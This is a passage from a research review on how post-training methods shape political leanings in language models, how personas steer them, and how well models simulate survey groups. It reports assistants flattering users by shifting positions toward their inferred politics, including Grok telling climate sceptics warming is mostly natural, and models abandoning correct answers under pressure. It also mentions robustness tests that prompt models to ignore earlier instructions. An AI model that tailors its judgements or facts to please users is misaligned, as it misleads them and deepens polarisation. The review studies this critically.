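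Reasoning before answering also reduced amplification. GPT-5.4 wrote 60 to 120 words of first-person reasoning for each SFT and DPO answer, and the trained models wrote their own reasoning before choosing an option. The models still picked up a lean, but their agreement scores on covered questions stayed close to the training mixture. This may not apply to commercial reasoning models, which learn to reason in other ways and on other tasks.

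### How much of the amplification comes from the scoring?

Counting only the most probable answer exaggerates small leans, as it can in Barmettler's questionnaire. A model that had learned an exact 60/40 split on every question would score 1.0 even though SFT had worked as intended.

Liu and colleagues checked whether the amplification came from counting only the model's top answer. They used a second score, based on the Wasserstein distance between the model's full answer distributions and those of the two groups. Amplification was smaller on this score for all five sequences, especially for SFT, but did not disappear. They conclude that it isn't a product of counting only the top answer, although the ranking of the sequences may depend on the score.

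However, the second score has a similar weakness. It reaches its maximum on a yes/no question once the model is at least as one-sided as the group it resembles. Suppose that 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans say "yes". A model that says "yes" 60% of the time is 5 points from Democrats and 15 from Republicans. The difference between these distances is 10 points, the same as the gap between the groups, so the model scores 1.0 although it has only reproduced a 60/40 training mixture. This could happen often, since Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the two parties' answers are similar on many questions.

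Answer confidence better shows how training changed the probabilities. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. After training on an even mixture, average confidence was below 0.25 with SFT alone, about 0.5 with SFT and GRPO, about 0.7 with SFT and DPO, and above 0.9 with all three. SFT seems to have kept much of the disagreement in the data, while DPO pushed the model towards one answer per question.

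DPO may have had this effect with balanced data because it amplified small accidental majorities on individual questions. Each question had 25 rewordings, an odd number, so the two groups' answers could not be exactly balanced on any single question. At β = 10, the strength used here, DPO turns a 13-to-12 majority into 69% and a 15-to-10 majority into 98%. Some of these majorities may have favoured one group and some the other, leaving the overall agreement score near 0.5.

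SFT and DPO would produce similar leans in a model's most probable answers, but a large sample of answers should include more of the minority's views if the model was trained only with SFT.

### Removing a lean

Further training can remove a lean, but some methods need much more opposing data than others. Liu and colleagues trained Llama with SFT on different mixtures of party data, then applied another training stage. The table shows the results for the two most extreme starting models. "Balanced" means an agreement score between 0.4 and 0.6.

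| Last stage | After SFT on only Republican answers | After SFT on only Democratic answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Balanced at 50% Democratic answers, Democratic from 60% | Balanced at 50% Republican answers, Republican from 60% |
| DPO | Balanced at 70% Democratic answers, Democratic from 80% | Still Democratic at 60% Republican answers, Republican from 70% |
| GRPO | Still Republican at 100% Democratic answers | Still Democratic at 70% Republican answers, balanced from 80% |

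A second round of SFT with a final mixture between 40% and 60% restored equal agreement in all three base models, whatever their initial lean. DPO on an even mixture left models close to where they had started.

The formula explains why DPO behaves this way. With an even mixture, neither view has a reward advantage, so Δ is zero, the factor exp(βΔ) is 1, and the odds stay the same. If the starting model gives one view 99% of the time, DPO at β = 10 should need about 61% opposing answers in the mixture to bring the odds to even. If it gives that view 99.99% of the time, DPO should need about 72%. The turning points in the table are roughly in this range. SFT has no term that refers to the starting model, so it fits the new answers regardless of the old lean.

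GRPO's failure is probably another result of limited sampling. If each answer has a 1% chance of expressing the opposing view, about 92% of groups of eight answers won't contain that view, so training can't reward it in those groups.

Leans were hardest to remove when the sequence included both DPO and GRPO. With DPO first, no final mixture restored balance for 4 of the 11 starting models based on Llama, 5 of those based on Qwen and 8 of those based on OLMo. With GRPO first, the numbers were 3, 7 and 0, so the effect of the order depends on the base model.

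The training settings may account for part of the difference between methods. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, was 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO and GRPO. Gaps like this are common in practice, but GRPO might have removed more of the lean with a higher learning rate.

### Stability and distillation

Two models can have the same final agreement score and still react differently to attempts to change their answers. Liu and colleagues tried to change answers by prompting the model with claims that other people held the opposing answer, prompting it to ignore earlier instructions, directly altering its internal activity, and changing its parameters.

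For Llama, the lean a model had after the first SFT stage mattered most for how readily prompts and changes to internal activity shifted its answers. Models that were balanced after that stage shifted more readily than models with a clear lean, even if their final agreement scores were similar. When the parameters were changed instead, models were less stable if later training had moved them away from their first lean. An agreement score therefore doesn't show how firmly a lean is established. The finding on internal activity is less general because the effect varied between base models.

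A lean can also spread through distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. For each training sequence, the researchers chose two Llama teachers with opposite leans. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three datasets that did not ask for opinions, covering sentence completion, general knowledge and school mathematics. Three student models then learned from those answers.

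The students' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers' in every combination of training sequence, pair of groups, dataset and student. This was also true for survey questions that were not in the teachers' training data. The result held whether the answers were numbers, letters or full mathematical solutions, so a shared answer format can't explain it.

The comparison is between students of teachers with opposite leans, so it doesn't show how far an average student moved from its own starting point. It also doesn't identify what in the teachers' answers passed on the lean. The result still matters because many developers train on text written by other models, and removing political questions from that text may not be enough to keep out those models' leans.

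### Ordinary training data

Liu and colleagues trained their models almost entirely on survey answers, whereas developers use broad collections of requests and responses. The team still found amplification when they added general tasks, trained all the parameters, or started from instruction-tuned models. But *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about the kind of data developers ordinarily use.

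The researchers trained four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, and tested them repeatedly during training. In each test, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They answered each question five times in their own words, and GPT-4o rated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The researchers checked 100 of these ratings by hand and found them consistent with their own judgements.

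Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the answers early in training, and the direction depended on the data. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, raised Llama 3 3B's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the change in the first 9% of training steps. Training on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, raised that probability by only 1 point but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 15 points.

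These changes reflect the data. In WildChat, 62.8% of the examples related to the test topics were neutral, and in Alpaca, 61.9% were supportive. Neither dataset is mainly meant to teach political views, so a developer could change a model's survey answers just by choosing a different set of general instructions.

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with three preference methods. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is the algorithm developers have traditionally used for RLHF's reinforcement learning stage. SimPO is a simpler relative of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting version. When they trained on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, the probability of a neutral answer changed as follows, in percentage points.

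| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as "minimal to no value drift". Most are much smaller than the effect of SFT on WildChat, but the larger ones are too big to fit that description. All nine figures are negative, so each method made the models somewhat less neutral. On immigration and climate change, PPO and SimPO mainly increased support, while DPO mainly increased opposition.

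The researchers think the change was limited because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually take the same position. They compared the two answers' positions in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and found that most pairs differed very little. People may have preferred one answer because it was clearer or more detailed. Such pairs give neither view a reward advantage, so Δ in the formula is close to zero and even a large β has almost no effect.

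### Do the two studies conflict?

SFT moved the models' answers towards the training data in both studies. The DPO results appear to conflict, but the two studies used very different preference pairs. The preferred and rejected answers always came from opposing groups in Liu and colleagues' data, while those in UltraFeedback seldom differed in opinion.

To test whether this difference matters, Bhatia and colleagues built a third preference dataset. For 9,453 prompts, a Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a position and another opposing it. In one version, the supporting answer was always preferred, and in the other it was always rejected. The table compares the change in support for immigration, in percentage points, for Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat.

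| Method | UltraFeedback | Pairs that favour immigration |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +11 | 0 |
| DPO | +2 | +53 |
| SimPO | +18 | +15 |

The difference between the datasets is large enough to explain the apparent conflict over DPO. DPO changes a model's opinions considerably when the two answers in each pair express different opinions, and very little otherwise. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only partway toward that position, because the model rarely took it after SFT alone. This matches Liu and colleagues' finding that a model's starting lean limits how far DPO can shift its opinions.

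The opinion gap doesn't explain the results for PPO and SimPO, which both changed support for immigration at least as much with ordinary data as with pairs designed to change it. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. But their penalty weight of 0.05, equivalent to an inverse temperature of 20, would in theory still allow a very large shift if the reward model clearly favoured one side. PPO had probably not come close to its optimum.

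One likely reason is that the learning rate was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO. These were the recommended settings for each method, so the comparison is useful to developers who follow common practice, but it is weaker evidence that DPO is inherently better at changing opinions. Reinforcement learning can also produce a large shift. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, RLHF on one-sided data strongly moved default answers, and the paper links such training to a loss of steerability.

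The studies also measure different things. Liu and colleagues' agreement score shows which of two groups a model resembles. It has no category for neutrality, so it could miss WildChat's largest effect, which was to make answers more neutral.

Neither study can show which training stage gave a particular commercial model its lean, because that depends on preference data that developers rarely publish. Developers who want even-handed models may well train them on pairs in which a balanced answer is preferred to a partisan one. The answers in such pairs would differ in opinion much more than those in UltraFeedback, so preference training could change the model's answers far more than it did in Bhatia and colleagues' tests with standard data.

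## How far can instructions and personas move the answers?

Instruction-tuned models will usually argue for a position if the prompt names it. They are less reliable when the prompt gives only an identity and the model must infer the matching opinions. Several current assistants also change their answers, or whether they answer at all, depending on views the user has mentioned in passing.

### Three abilities called steerability

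Researchers use the word "steerability" for at least three abilities, which differ in how much of the opinion the prompt supplies.

| What the prompt contains | Example | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| A stated position | "Argue for stricter gun laws." | How to defend the position |
| A persona | "Answer as a conservative." | What such a person probably thinks |
| Examples, or remarks by the user | A few earlier statements by the same person | Whose perspective this is, and what it implies for a new question |

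A debate coach needs only the first ability, a researcher who simulates survey respondents relies on the second, and a personalised assistant relies on the third. A model can be good at one and poor at another, so a claim that a model is "steerable" means little unless the reader knows which kind of prompt the researchers used.

Answers to any of these prompts show how the model responds under that prompt. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed models on ideological scales by telling them to respond as a voter, a legislator or a judge. It describes the results as "role-conditioned" patterns, not as commitments the models would express in every context.

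### Steering towards groups in 2023

Santurkar and colleagues used personas to steer models towards 22 groups on OpinionQA. Most of the models moved somewhat closer to the group in the prompt, but ada, one of OpenAI's base models, did not.

Steering improved scores by about the same amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. For example, if steering raises a model's score from 0.76 to 0.80 for liberals and from 0.70 to 0.74 for conservatives, the model represents both groups better but still scores 0.06 higher for liberals. In the actual results, none of the gaps disappeared for any model. They were smallest for text-davinci-002, which was also among the models that adapted best to liberals.

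A model that gave the typical Democratic answer with near certainty would still lose points on the alignment score, so these modest gains don't show that the models failed to express a group's usual view.

### Personas that break the stereotype

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, combined the first two kinds of steering. Each persona had a demographic trait and a stated position, such as a political liberal who supports a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. They took 60 positions from the OpinionQA data and asked seven models, all from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, to write statements from the persona's point of view. GPT-4 classified each statement as supporting the stated position or its opposite, and its labels agreed closely with those of human raters on a sample of 1,200 statements.

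The researchers called a persona "incongruous" if its position was less common among people with its demographic trait. Such people are not rare, since 44.5% of self-described liberals and conservatives in Pew's data held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. The table shows how often the statements supported the position in the prompt.

| Topic of the position | Typical for the group | Unusual for the group |
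|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Although the prompt always stated the position, the models wrote in favour of the opposite one in about a quarter of the statements for unusual political personas. Liu, Diab and Fried think the demographic label made the models more likely to express the opinion they associate with the group. Even GPT-3.5, which followed typical political personas practically every time, did so only 83.5% of the time for unusual ones.

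The fine-tuning method seemed to matter too. Llama-based models trained with RLHF supported the stated position 90.3% of the time, compared with 87.8% for DPO and 81.1% for SFT alone. The RLHF models followed positions associated with liberals and women more readily than those associated with conservatives and men. However, Meta trained the RLHF models on different data from the other two, so the method may not be the cause.

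The models that followed instructions better also produced less varied statements. On one measure of how much the statements differed in meaning, the 70-billion-parameter SFT model scored 0.535, the RLHF model of the same size scored 0.415, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.186. A researcher who asked GPT-3.5 for statements from fifty conservatives would have received nearly the same opinion from almost all of them.

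### Does the default answer limit steering?

Liu, Diab and Fried found that a model's default answers barely predict which positions it will resist. They gave models the original survey questions and compared each model's preferred answer with the position it was easier to steer towards. The two matched 51.5% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. A model's probability of choosing a position in the survey explained only 1.8% of the variation in how well it could write in support of that position (R² = 0.018).

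Part of the reason may be that there was little variation to explain. Most models followed a position named in the prompt around 90% of the time, which left little room for a default preference to affect the answers. The default answers also came from the probabilities of single survey options, which are unstable in models of that generation. The result is still a good reason not to call a model "unable to represent conservatives" just because it picks liberal answers on a questionnaire.

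A test with less explicit prompts seems to suggest the opposite. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) steered six small instruction-tuned models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft towards and away from 32 traits, including political views. The system prompt told the model to abide by certain principles and listed one or more statements typical of a trait, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work." The researchers then showed the model other statements about the same trait and asked whether it would say them.

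The steerability index measures how far a model's answers moved in the intended direction, as a share of the full distance between always showing the trait and never showing it. With one example statement, Llama 3 8B moved 0.17 towards political traits on average and 0.50 away from them. The older Granite 13B moved only 0.07 towards them and 0.08 away. Models usually moved further when given more statements, although one Phi-3 model sometimes moved less.

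Miehling and colleagues conclude that a model's baseline significantly affects how far prompts can move it. This effect comes partly from how the index is calculated. A model that already gives trait-consistent answers 90% of the time can move only about 0.1 further in that direction but 0.9 in the other, even if it follows both prompts perfectly. The index therefore reflects both the model's resistance to a prompt and how much room it has left to move.

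The two studies are compatible if a model's default behaviour matters more when the prompt leaves more to be inferred. An instruction to support military spending specifies the position to take, whereas a single statement about thoroughness leaves open how far the principle extends, and the model's default behaviour can fill that gap. Neither study tested this directly by giving the same models the same positions in both forms.

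More recent evidence suggests that larger models respond more strongly to personas. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave models political personas and plotted their answers on a political compass. The answers spread further apart as model size increased, most clearly in Google's Gemma family. Detailed persona descriptions moved larger models further towards the economic extremes than short descriptions did, while small models responded similarly to both. Both model families tested were easier to steer in some directions than in others.

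The same comparison helps interpret default scores. A small model may score near the centre of the compass because it gives moderate answers, or because it hasn't understood the propositions. If personas hardly move its score, the second explanation is more likely. *Navigating the digital spectrum* treats one such score as a weak signal rather than evidence of centrism.

For large models, a persona can almost completely override the model's default answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites an audit by Bućan and colleagues in which the persona in the system prompt, not the choice of model, determined the answers to political questionnaires.

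In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) define "ideological depth" as the robustness and complexity of a model's internal political representations, and they regard steerability as a way of observing it. But a steering score alone is ambiguous, and an easily steered model may still have a settled leaning. A model may adopt a conservative persona easily because it has learned a great deal about conservative thought, or because it repeats whatever the prompt suggests. It may resist the persona because it has a firm leaning, because its developer trained it to decline, or because it knows too little about conservative thought to imitate it.

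### Steering that nobody asked for

In all the tests described so far, the researcher wanted the model to adopt a perspective. Timoneda examined what happens when a user only reveals their own. In July 2026, the audit tested six assistants using 7,500 scripted conversations that varied only in the user's political identity.

In the abortion conversations, a scripted user greeted the assistant, explained why the topic was on their mind, gave their view over several messages and thanked it. The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer, without indicating which answer they wanted. The user had one of five political identities, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, with 50 conversations for each. The user never gave a party label, but every assistant put the identities in the right order when asked afterwards to place the user on an ideological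 scale.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored the replies from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (always legal). Outright refusals and balanced discussions that endorsed neither side counted as taking no position.

| Assistant | Replies with no position | Scored answers to the five identities | Lowest and highest average score by identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 649 | 4.82 to 8.40 |
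| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 178 | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 135 | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 122 | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 65 | mostly answered one group |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 0 | none |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone and adjusted its position to the user's politics. Its answers to strongly liberal users supported legal abortion in nearly all cases, while its answers to strongly conservative users were close to a compromise. Its answers averaged 6.79 when it had no information about the user, so it moved in both directions from its default.

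The user's identity mainly affected whether Claude took a position. Claude did so in 35% of replies to strongly conservative users and about 3% of replies to everyone else. Some of those answers favoured legal abortion and others opposed it, so Claude was not simply agreeing with the user. It may have taken a position more often because a very strict view is easier to answer specifically. Once the strongly conservative user had finished setting out their position, Claude's replies leaned towards that position but always argued for exceptions, such as ectopic pregnancy or rape.

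The results for GPT-5.5 are the most reliable. The other assistants took positions so rarely that the users who received answers may not be comparable across identities. To test whether this mattered, Timoneda gave every missing answer the score that would most weaken the pattern. On abortion, only GPT-5.5's shift towards the user held. Under a less extreme correction, the shift also held for the other assistants that answered, except Claude. The choice of judges could also matter because both were among the models tested, but the main results held with either judge alone.

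Counting only the answers to the final question would miss some of the shift. DeepSeek and Mistral usually declined to say whether abortion should be legal, but they had already sided with the user earlier in the conversation. By the time users last stated their views, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. Grok instead argued against strongly liberal users, in favor of restrictions.

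### How the topic changes the effect

The audit included a harmless control question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza. All six assistants shifted towards the user's taste, and Grok moved by more than four points on the ten-point scale for each step from dislike to indifference to liking. Gemma, which never took a position on abortion, moved almost as much. Timoneda concludes that political restraint is a policy and not an inability to adapt. This seems right, although some assistants still avoided the pizza question fairly often, with Mistral taking no position in 58% of its replies.

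Four of the assistants gave nearly the same answer on climate change to sceptics and to people who accepted the evidence. Gemma took a position with sceptics only a little more than half the time, but when it did, it stayed close to the scientific consensus. Grok changed the content of its answers, scoring 9.64 with users who had revealed nothing and 6.78 with strong sceptics on a scale where 10 is the consensus. In a fifth to a third of its answers to sceptics, it said the warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated.

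Only part of that fall came from matching the user, since Grok also scored only 8.35 with users who strongly accepted the evidence. Something about the longer conversation seems to have weakened its answers whatever the user's view, and users' scepticism seems to have weakened them further.

All the assistants condemned Nazism, even when the user had expressed sympathy for the period. On Catalan independence, which is contested, the assistants again differed, and three of them took a different approach than in the abortion test. Claude took no position in 96% of cases, whatever the user's identity, while DeepSeek answered most users and shifted towards their views. Grok leaned against independence with every kind of user, but how often it took a position now depended on who was asking.

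An assistant can also apply what it has inferred about a user to a new subject. At the end of each abortion conversation, the user asked whether people should have free access to guns. Only Grok's answers followed the ideology suggested by the user's view on abortion. This is purely the third kind of steering, because nobody had given Grok an opinion about guns or asked it to take the user's side.

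### Two releases of Grok

Timoneda had run the same abortion scripts on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. The comparison was not in the preregistered plan and relies on one judge, GPT-5.5, but the difference is large.

Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user had pressed it twice. It then answered mainly liberals, including 56% of strongly liberal users and 68% of moderately liberal ones. It agreed with users on both sides, and its answers averaged 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives.

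Grok 4.3 took positions earlier and answered conservatively more often than its predecessor. By the second request for a direct answer, it took a position with 62% of moderately conservative users. It still moved towards conservative users, averaging 3.58 with moderate conservatives and 0.83 with strong ones, but it no longer agreed with liberals, and its scores with strong liberals were between 3.9 and 4.7.

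If replies without a position count as 5, the average changed only from 5.10 to 4.72, so a conventional bias test could easily have missed the difference. The new pattern fits the stated political aims of xAI, Grok's developer, but Timoneda points out that one can't tell from the data whether the company intended it or it was a side effect of other training. A default score from an older release is therefore weak evidence of how a later release will treat particular users.

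### Asking for an opinion and arguing for one

Timoneda's users stated their views but didn't argue for them at length. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) compared asking assistants for their opinions with arguing for one side, using 13 assistants and 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. Another language model played the user for five turns. In the direct test, it asked for the assistant's opinion with growing pressure. In the indirect test, it made increasingly forceful arguments for one side and never asked for an opinion.

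The simulated user supported the claim in some conversations, opposed it in others and was undecided in the rest. A judge classified the assistant's last reply in each conversation. If the assistant's verdict followed whichever side the user took, the researchers counted this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

The median rate was 50% in the direct test and 79% in the indirect one. This is an increase of about 1.6 times, less than the two to three times reported in the paper's summary, though individual assistants may have changed more than the medians. Most assistants that seemed to have an opinion under direct questioning sided with the user in a sustained argument. The simulated user's capability appeared to matter only when the assistant started with an opinion.

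With the indirect test, it is hard to tell whether a model has given in or been persuaded. Both sides have serious arguments on euthanasia and racial quotas, so a fair-minded assistant that hears only one side might reasonably concede more to it. This defence is much weaker for the six topics that Nogueira and colleagues expect scientific consensus to settle, such as whether the Earth is flat.

Other work they cite is stronger evidence against the charitable reading. Kim and Khashabi found that models reversed their assessments when a user pushed back, even though the same models judged both arguments correctly when shown them side by side. The quality of the arguments therefore doesn't explain the reversals.

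### When models begin to side with the user

Many researchers, including Timoneda, attribute this behaviour to preference training. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by measuring three open models after each stage of training.

One of their three tests concerned opinions. The model read a description of a user's background and beliefs, then had to choose between two positions in politics, philosophy or language research. The table shows how often it chose the position that matched the user's beliefs. A rate of 50% would mean no tendency either way.

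| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

All three models already favoured the user's side before post-training. Text that opens with someone's beliefs usually continues in a way that fits them, so a base model may simply be predicting what that person would say, which is hardly flattery. After post-training, the same tendency shapes answers that the assistant gives as its own.

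The stage that added most differed between models. In SmolLM3 it was an extra round of training between pre-training and SFT, and in Tülu 3 it was SFT. In OLMo 3 it was the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which added 11.7 points even though such tasks have no obvious connection to agreeing with people. Preference training added 7.2 points to Tülu 3, 2.2 to OLMo 3 and nothing to SmolLM3.

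Yang, Zehr and colleagues emphasise that, on all three tests, the models after SFT already scored at least 85% as high as the final models. On the opinion test, this comparison understates the importance of the later stages, because a model with no tendency to agree would still score 50%. Measured from 50%, OLMo 3 after SFT had 68% of its final tendency to agree, Tülu 3 had 80%, and SmolLM3 had all of it.

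The other two tests covered giving up correct answers under pressure and giving excessive reassurance in personal advice. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of test and model, by 4.2 points on average. The researchers also used the models' internal activity to estimate how strongly the training examples were associated with sycophancy. The association was broadly similar for SFT and preference training examples, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples.

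This is good evidence that preference training is not the only cause, at least for small open models. Human preferences may still contribute. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers were more strongly associated with sycophancy than the rejected ones. Much of the SFT data also came from commercial models that had gone through preference training, so the open models could have picked up sycophancy from that text.

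### Adapting to a user and flattering one

An assistant can make good use of what it knows about a user by picking relevant examples, skipping what the person already knows, or explaining which policy fits the values they have described. It flatters the user when it changes its own judgement, or its account of the facts, to please them.

A useful check is to reverse the user's opinion and leave the question unchanged. If two users with opposite principles on abortion each ask for help applying those principles to a new bill, they should get different answers, because the question refers to their values. If both ask about the evidence on the medical risks, the answers should agree. Grok's replies to climate sceptics fail this check, because a user's political identity has no bearing on what caused the warming.

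Most disagreement concerns questions of value, which have no correct answer. In the opinion test they use, Yang, Zehr and colleagues count any match with the user's beliefs as sycophancy. Miehling and colleagues, by contrast, want models that can reflect many value systems, and see tailoring responses to a user's preferences as one way to achieve this. They consider the alternative, a reply that balances every viewpoint, long and often unsatisfying. But they warn that a model may misjudge the user's preferences, which could lead to worse or biased answers for particular groups.

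An assistant can present a conclusion as following from the user's own premise ("If you believe that life begins at conception, this bill is consistent with your view") or as an independent judgement ("This bill is right"). A user who reads the second version may take it as outside support for a view that they supplied a minute earlier. The two replies can receive the same score when automatic scoring records only which side a reply favours.

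An assistant that agrees with its users may do harm across many conversations even where it does none in a single one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. An assistant that agreed with each user would look balanced on average, but no user would hear an opposing view from it, whereas one that gave everyone a somewhat left-of-centre answer would at least expose some users to disagreement.

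Selective answering is harder to classify. On abortion, Claude treated users unequally according to their political views, but this was not flattery, because its answers to strongly conservative users often disagreed with them. Whether the unequal treatment is a fault depends on the reason for it. Claude would be justified in speaking up to correct a dangerous claim about ectopic pregnancy, but a general readiness to debate conservatives and not liberals would be hard for a company that aims to treat both alike to defend.

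OpenAI counts a reply as biased when it amplifies the user's slant. But according to Timoneda, neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's statement on even-handedness specifies how an assistant should treat someone whose politics it has inferred. Users can't check how the assistant treats people with different politics, because each user sees only their own conversation. Timoneda proposes that developers report on three topics, one contested, one settled and one trivial. For each, they would publish how often the assistant takes a position, how that rate and the position itself change with the user's identity, and what its refusals convey.

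## Can a prompted model reproduce how a whole group answers?

A model can play one conservative convincingly by giving an opinion that many conservatives hold, but to reproduce conservatives as a group, it also has to reproduce their disagreements. A model that always gives the group's most common answer leaves out everyone who answers differently, and it can score worse than a model that splits its answers evenly regardless of the group.

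### Describing a group and answering for its members

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) scored five models of the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation by total variation distance. Here, that is the share of a model's answers that would have to change to match the group's. The questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey that asked people how likely they were to read particular books. Each prompt named a group, such as Democrats, and some also included the group's real results on five similar questions.

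The researchers obtained answer distributions in three ways. They took the token probabilities of the answer letters, had the model write 30 answers in one reply, or asked it to state a percentage for each option. The table shows the average error.

| Model | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
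| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The token probabilities of all three OpenAI and Meta models did worse than an even split, which would have scored 0.363. Every model did best when it stated percentages.

In a separate test, Meister and colleagues told models exactly how biased a coin was and asked for a flip. The token probabilities were still concentrated on one side, so lack of information can't explain why they are poor. The models' stated percentages and strings of flips came much closer to the bias in the prompt. Spreading out GPT-4's token probabilities with temperature scaling cut its survey error from 0.550 to 0.273, so they contained useful information but were far too concentrated. The same correction barely helped Llama.

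The strings had between 9% (GPT-3.5) and 44% (Opus) more error than the percentages. Chance variation may account for part of this gap, because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would have an error of 0.115.

Even the stated percentages were only moderately accurate. On the two US datasets, GPT-4 had an error of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers who guessed how a group had answered. Beating crowd workers is a weak standard, because people are known to be bad at guessing what the other party thinks. Some of the models' errors were also stereotypes. When prompted as Democrats, models gave "very likely to read" an average probability of 25% across books, while real Democrats chose that answer 12% of the time. Adding the group's results on five similar questions to the prompt greatly reduced this error.

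### Why separate answers don't add up to a group

When a model writes 30 answers in one reply, each answer can depend on the ones before it. Most simulated surveys instead use a separate request for each simulated respondent. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) examined this procedure, mainly with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

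The first prompts specified the distribution the model should produce. When asked to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, the model answered A in all 200 requests. When the percentages were swapped, it answered B in all 200. The instruction therefore affected the answer, but the model always gave the more probable option instead of varying its answers in the requested proportions. Across five such tasks, eight ways of asking for a single answer had average errors between 0.43 and 0.52, even when the prompt explained the problem or laid out a sampling procedure. A single request for percentages, or for a list of 20 answers, had an error of 0.03.

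GPT-4o put the answers in its lists in nearly the same order each time, which suggests that it was building a list with the right proportions rather than picking answers at random. Jang and colleagues therefore count lists as descriptions, while Meister and colleagues count their strings of 30 answers as simulation. Both studies found that stated percentages are more accurate than answers collected one by one.

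Raising the temperature can't correct answers this concentrated. In the 70/30 task, the log probabilities of A and B differed by 14.75, whereas a 70/30 split has a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Sampling divides this difference by the temperature, so the correct split would need a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

The researchers then tested GPT-4o on 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point scales. The model answered each question as 100 personas, each defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The distributions of its answers had an average error of 0.46 against Pew's results. Asking once for the percentages among the public, without any personas, gave an error of 0.22. To check whether the mix of personas caused the error, the researchers drew new ones from the people who had answered each question. The error was 0.48, so a better sample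 of personas didn't help.

In 57 of 100 combinations of persona and question, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 repeated requests. The six traits in a persona describe many people who disagree with one another, yet the model gives nearly all of them the same opinion. The repetition isn't a fault in itself, since most people would also repeat their answer. The result fits the finding that tuning narrows the spread of a model's answers. In all three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, the base model came closer to the requested distributions than its tuned version.

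Newer models have the same weakness to varying degrees. When asked to choose evenly among the numbers 1 to 5, GPT-5.4 had an error of 0.295 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an error of 0.800, because it gave the same number every time. Both wrote perfectly balanced lists, though. Jang and colleagues tested these models only on artificial tasks. Their survey results cover only GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of the gap for current commercial models on real survey questions is uncertain.

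Asking a model to describe how a particular group answers also works better than asking it to answer as a member of that group. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) used 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. The study divided respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. For each group and question, GPT-4o mini either stated the percentage of the group that would choose each answer or answered 20 times as a member of the group, with a short justification each time.

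The stated percentages were closer to the real distribution than the simulated individuals' answers in 1,299 of 1,680 cases (77.3%). The simulated answers varied far too little, and in many cases all 20 were the same. This uniformity helped only where the real group was nearly unanimous, because the stated percentages then showed too much disagreement. The stated percentages were somewhat less accurate for conservatives than for moderates.

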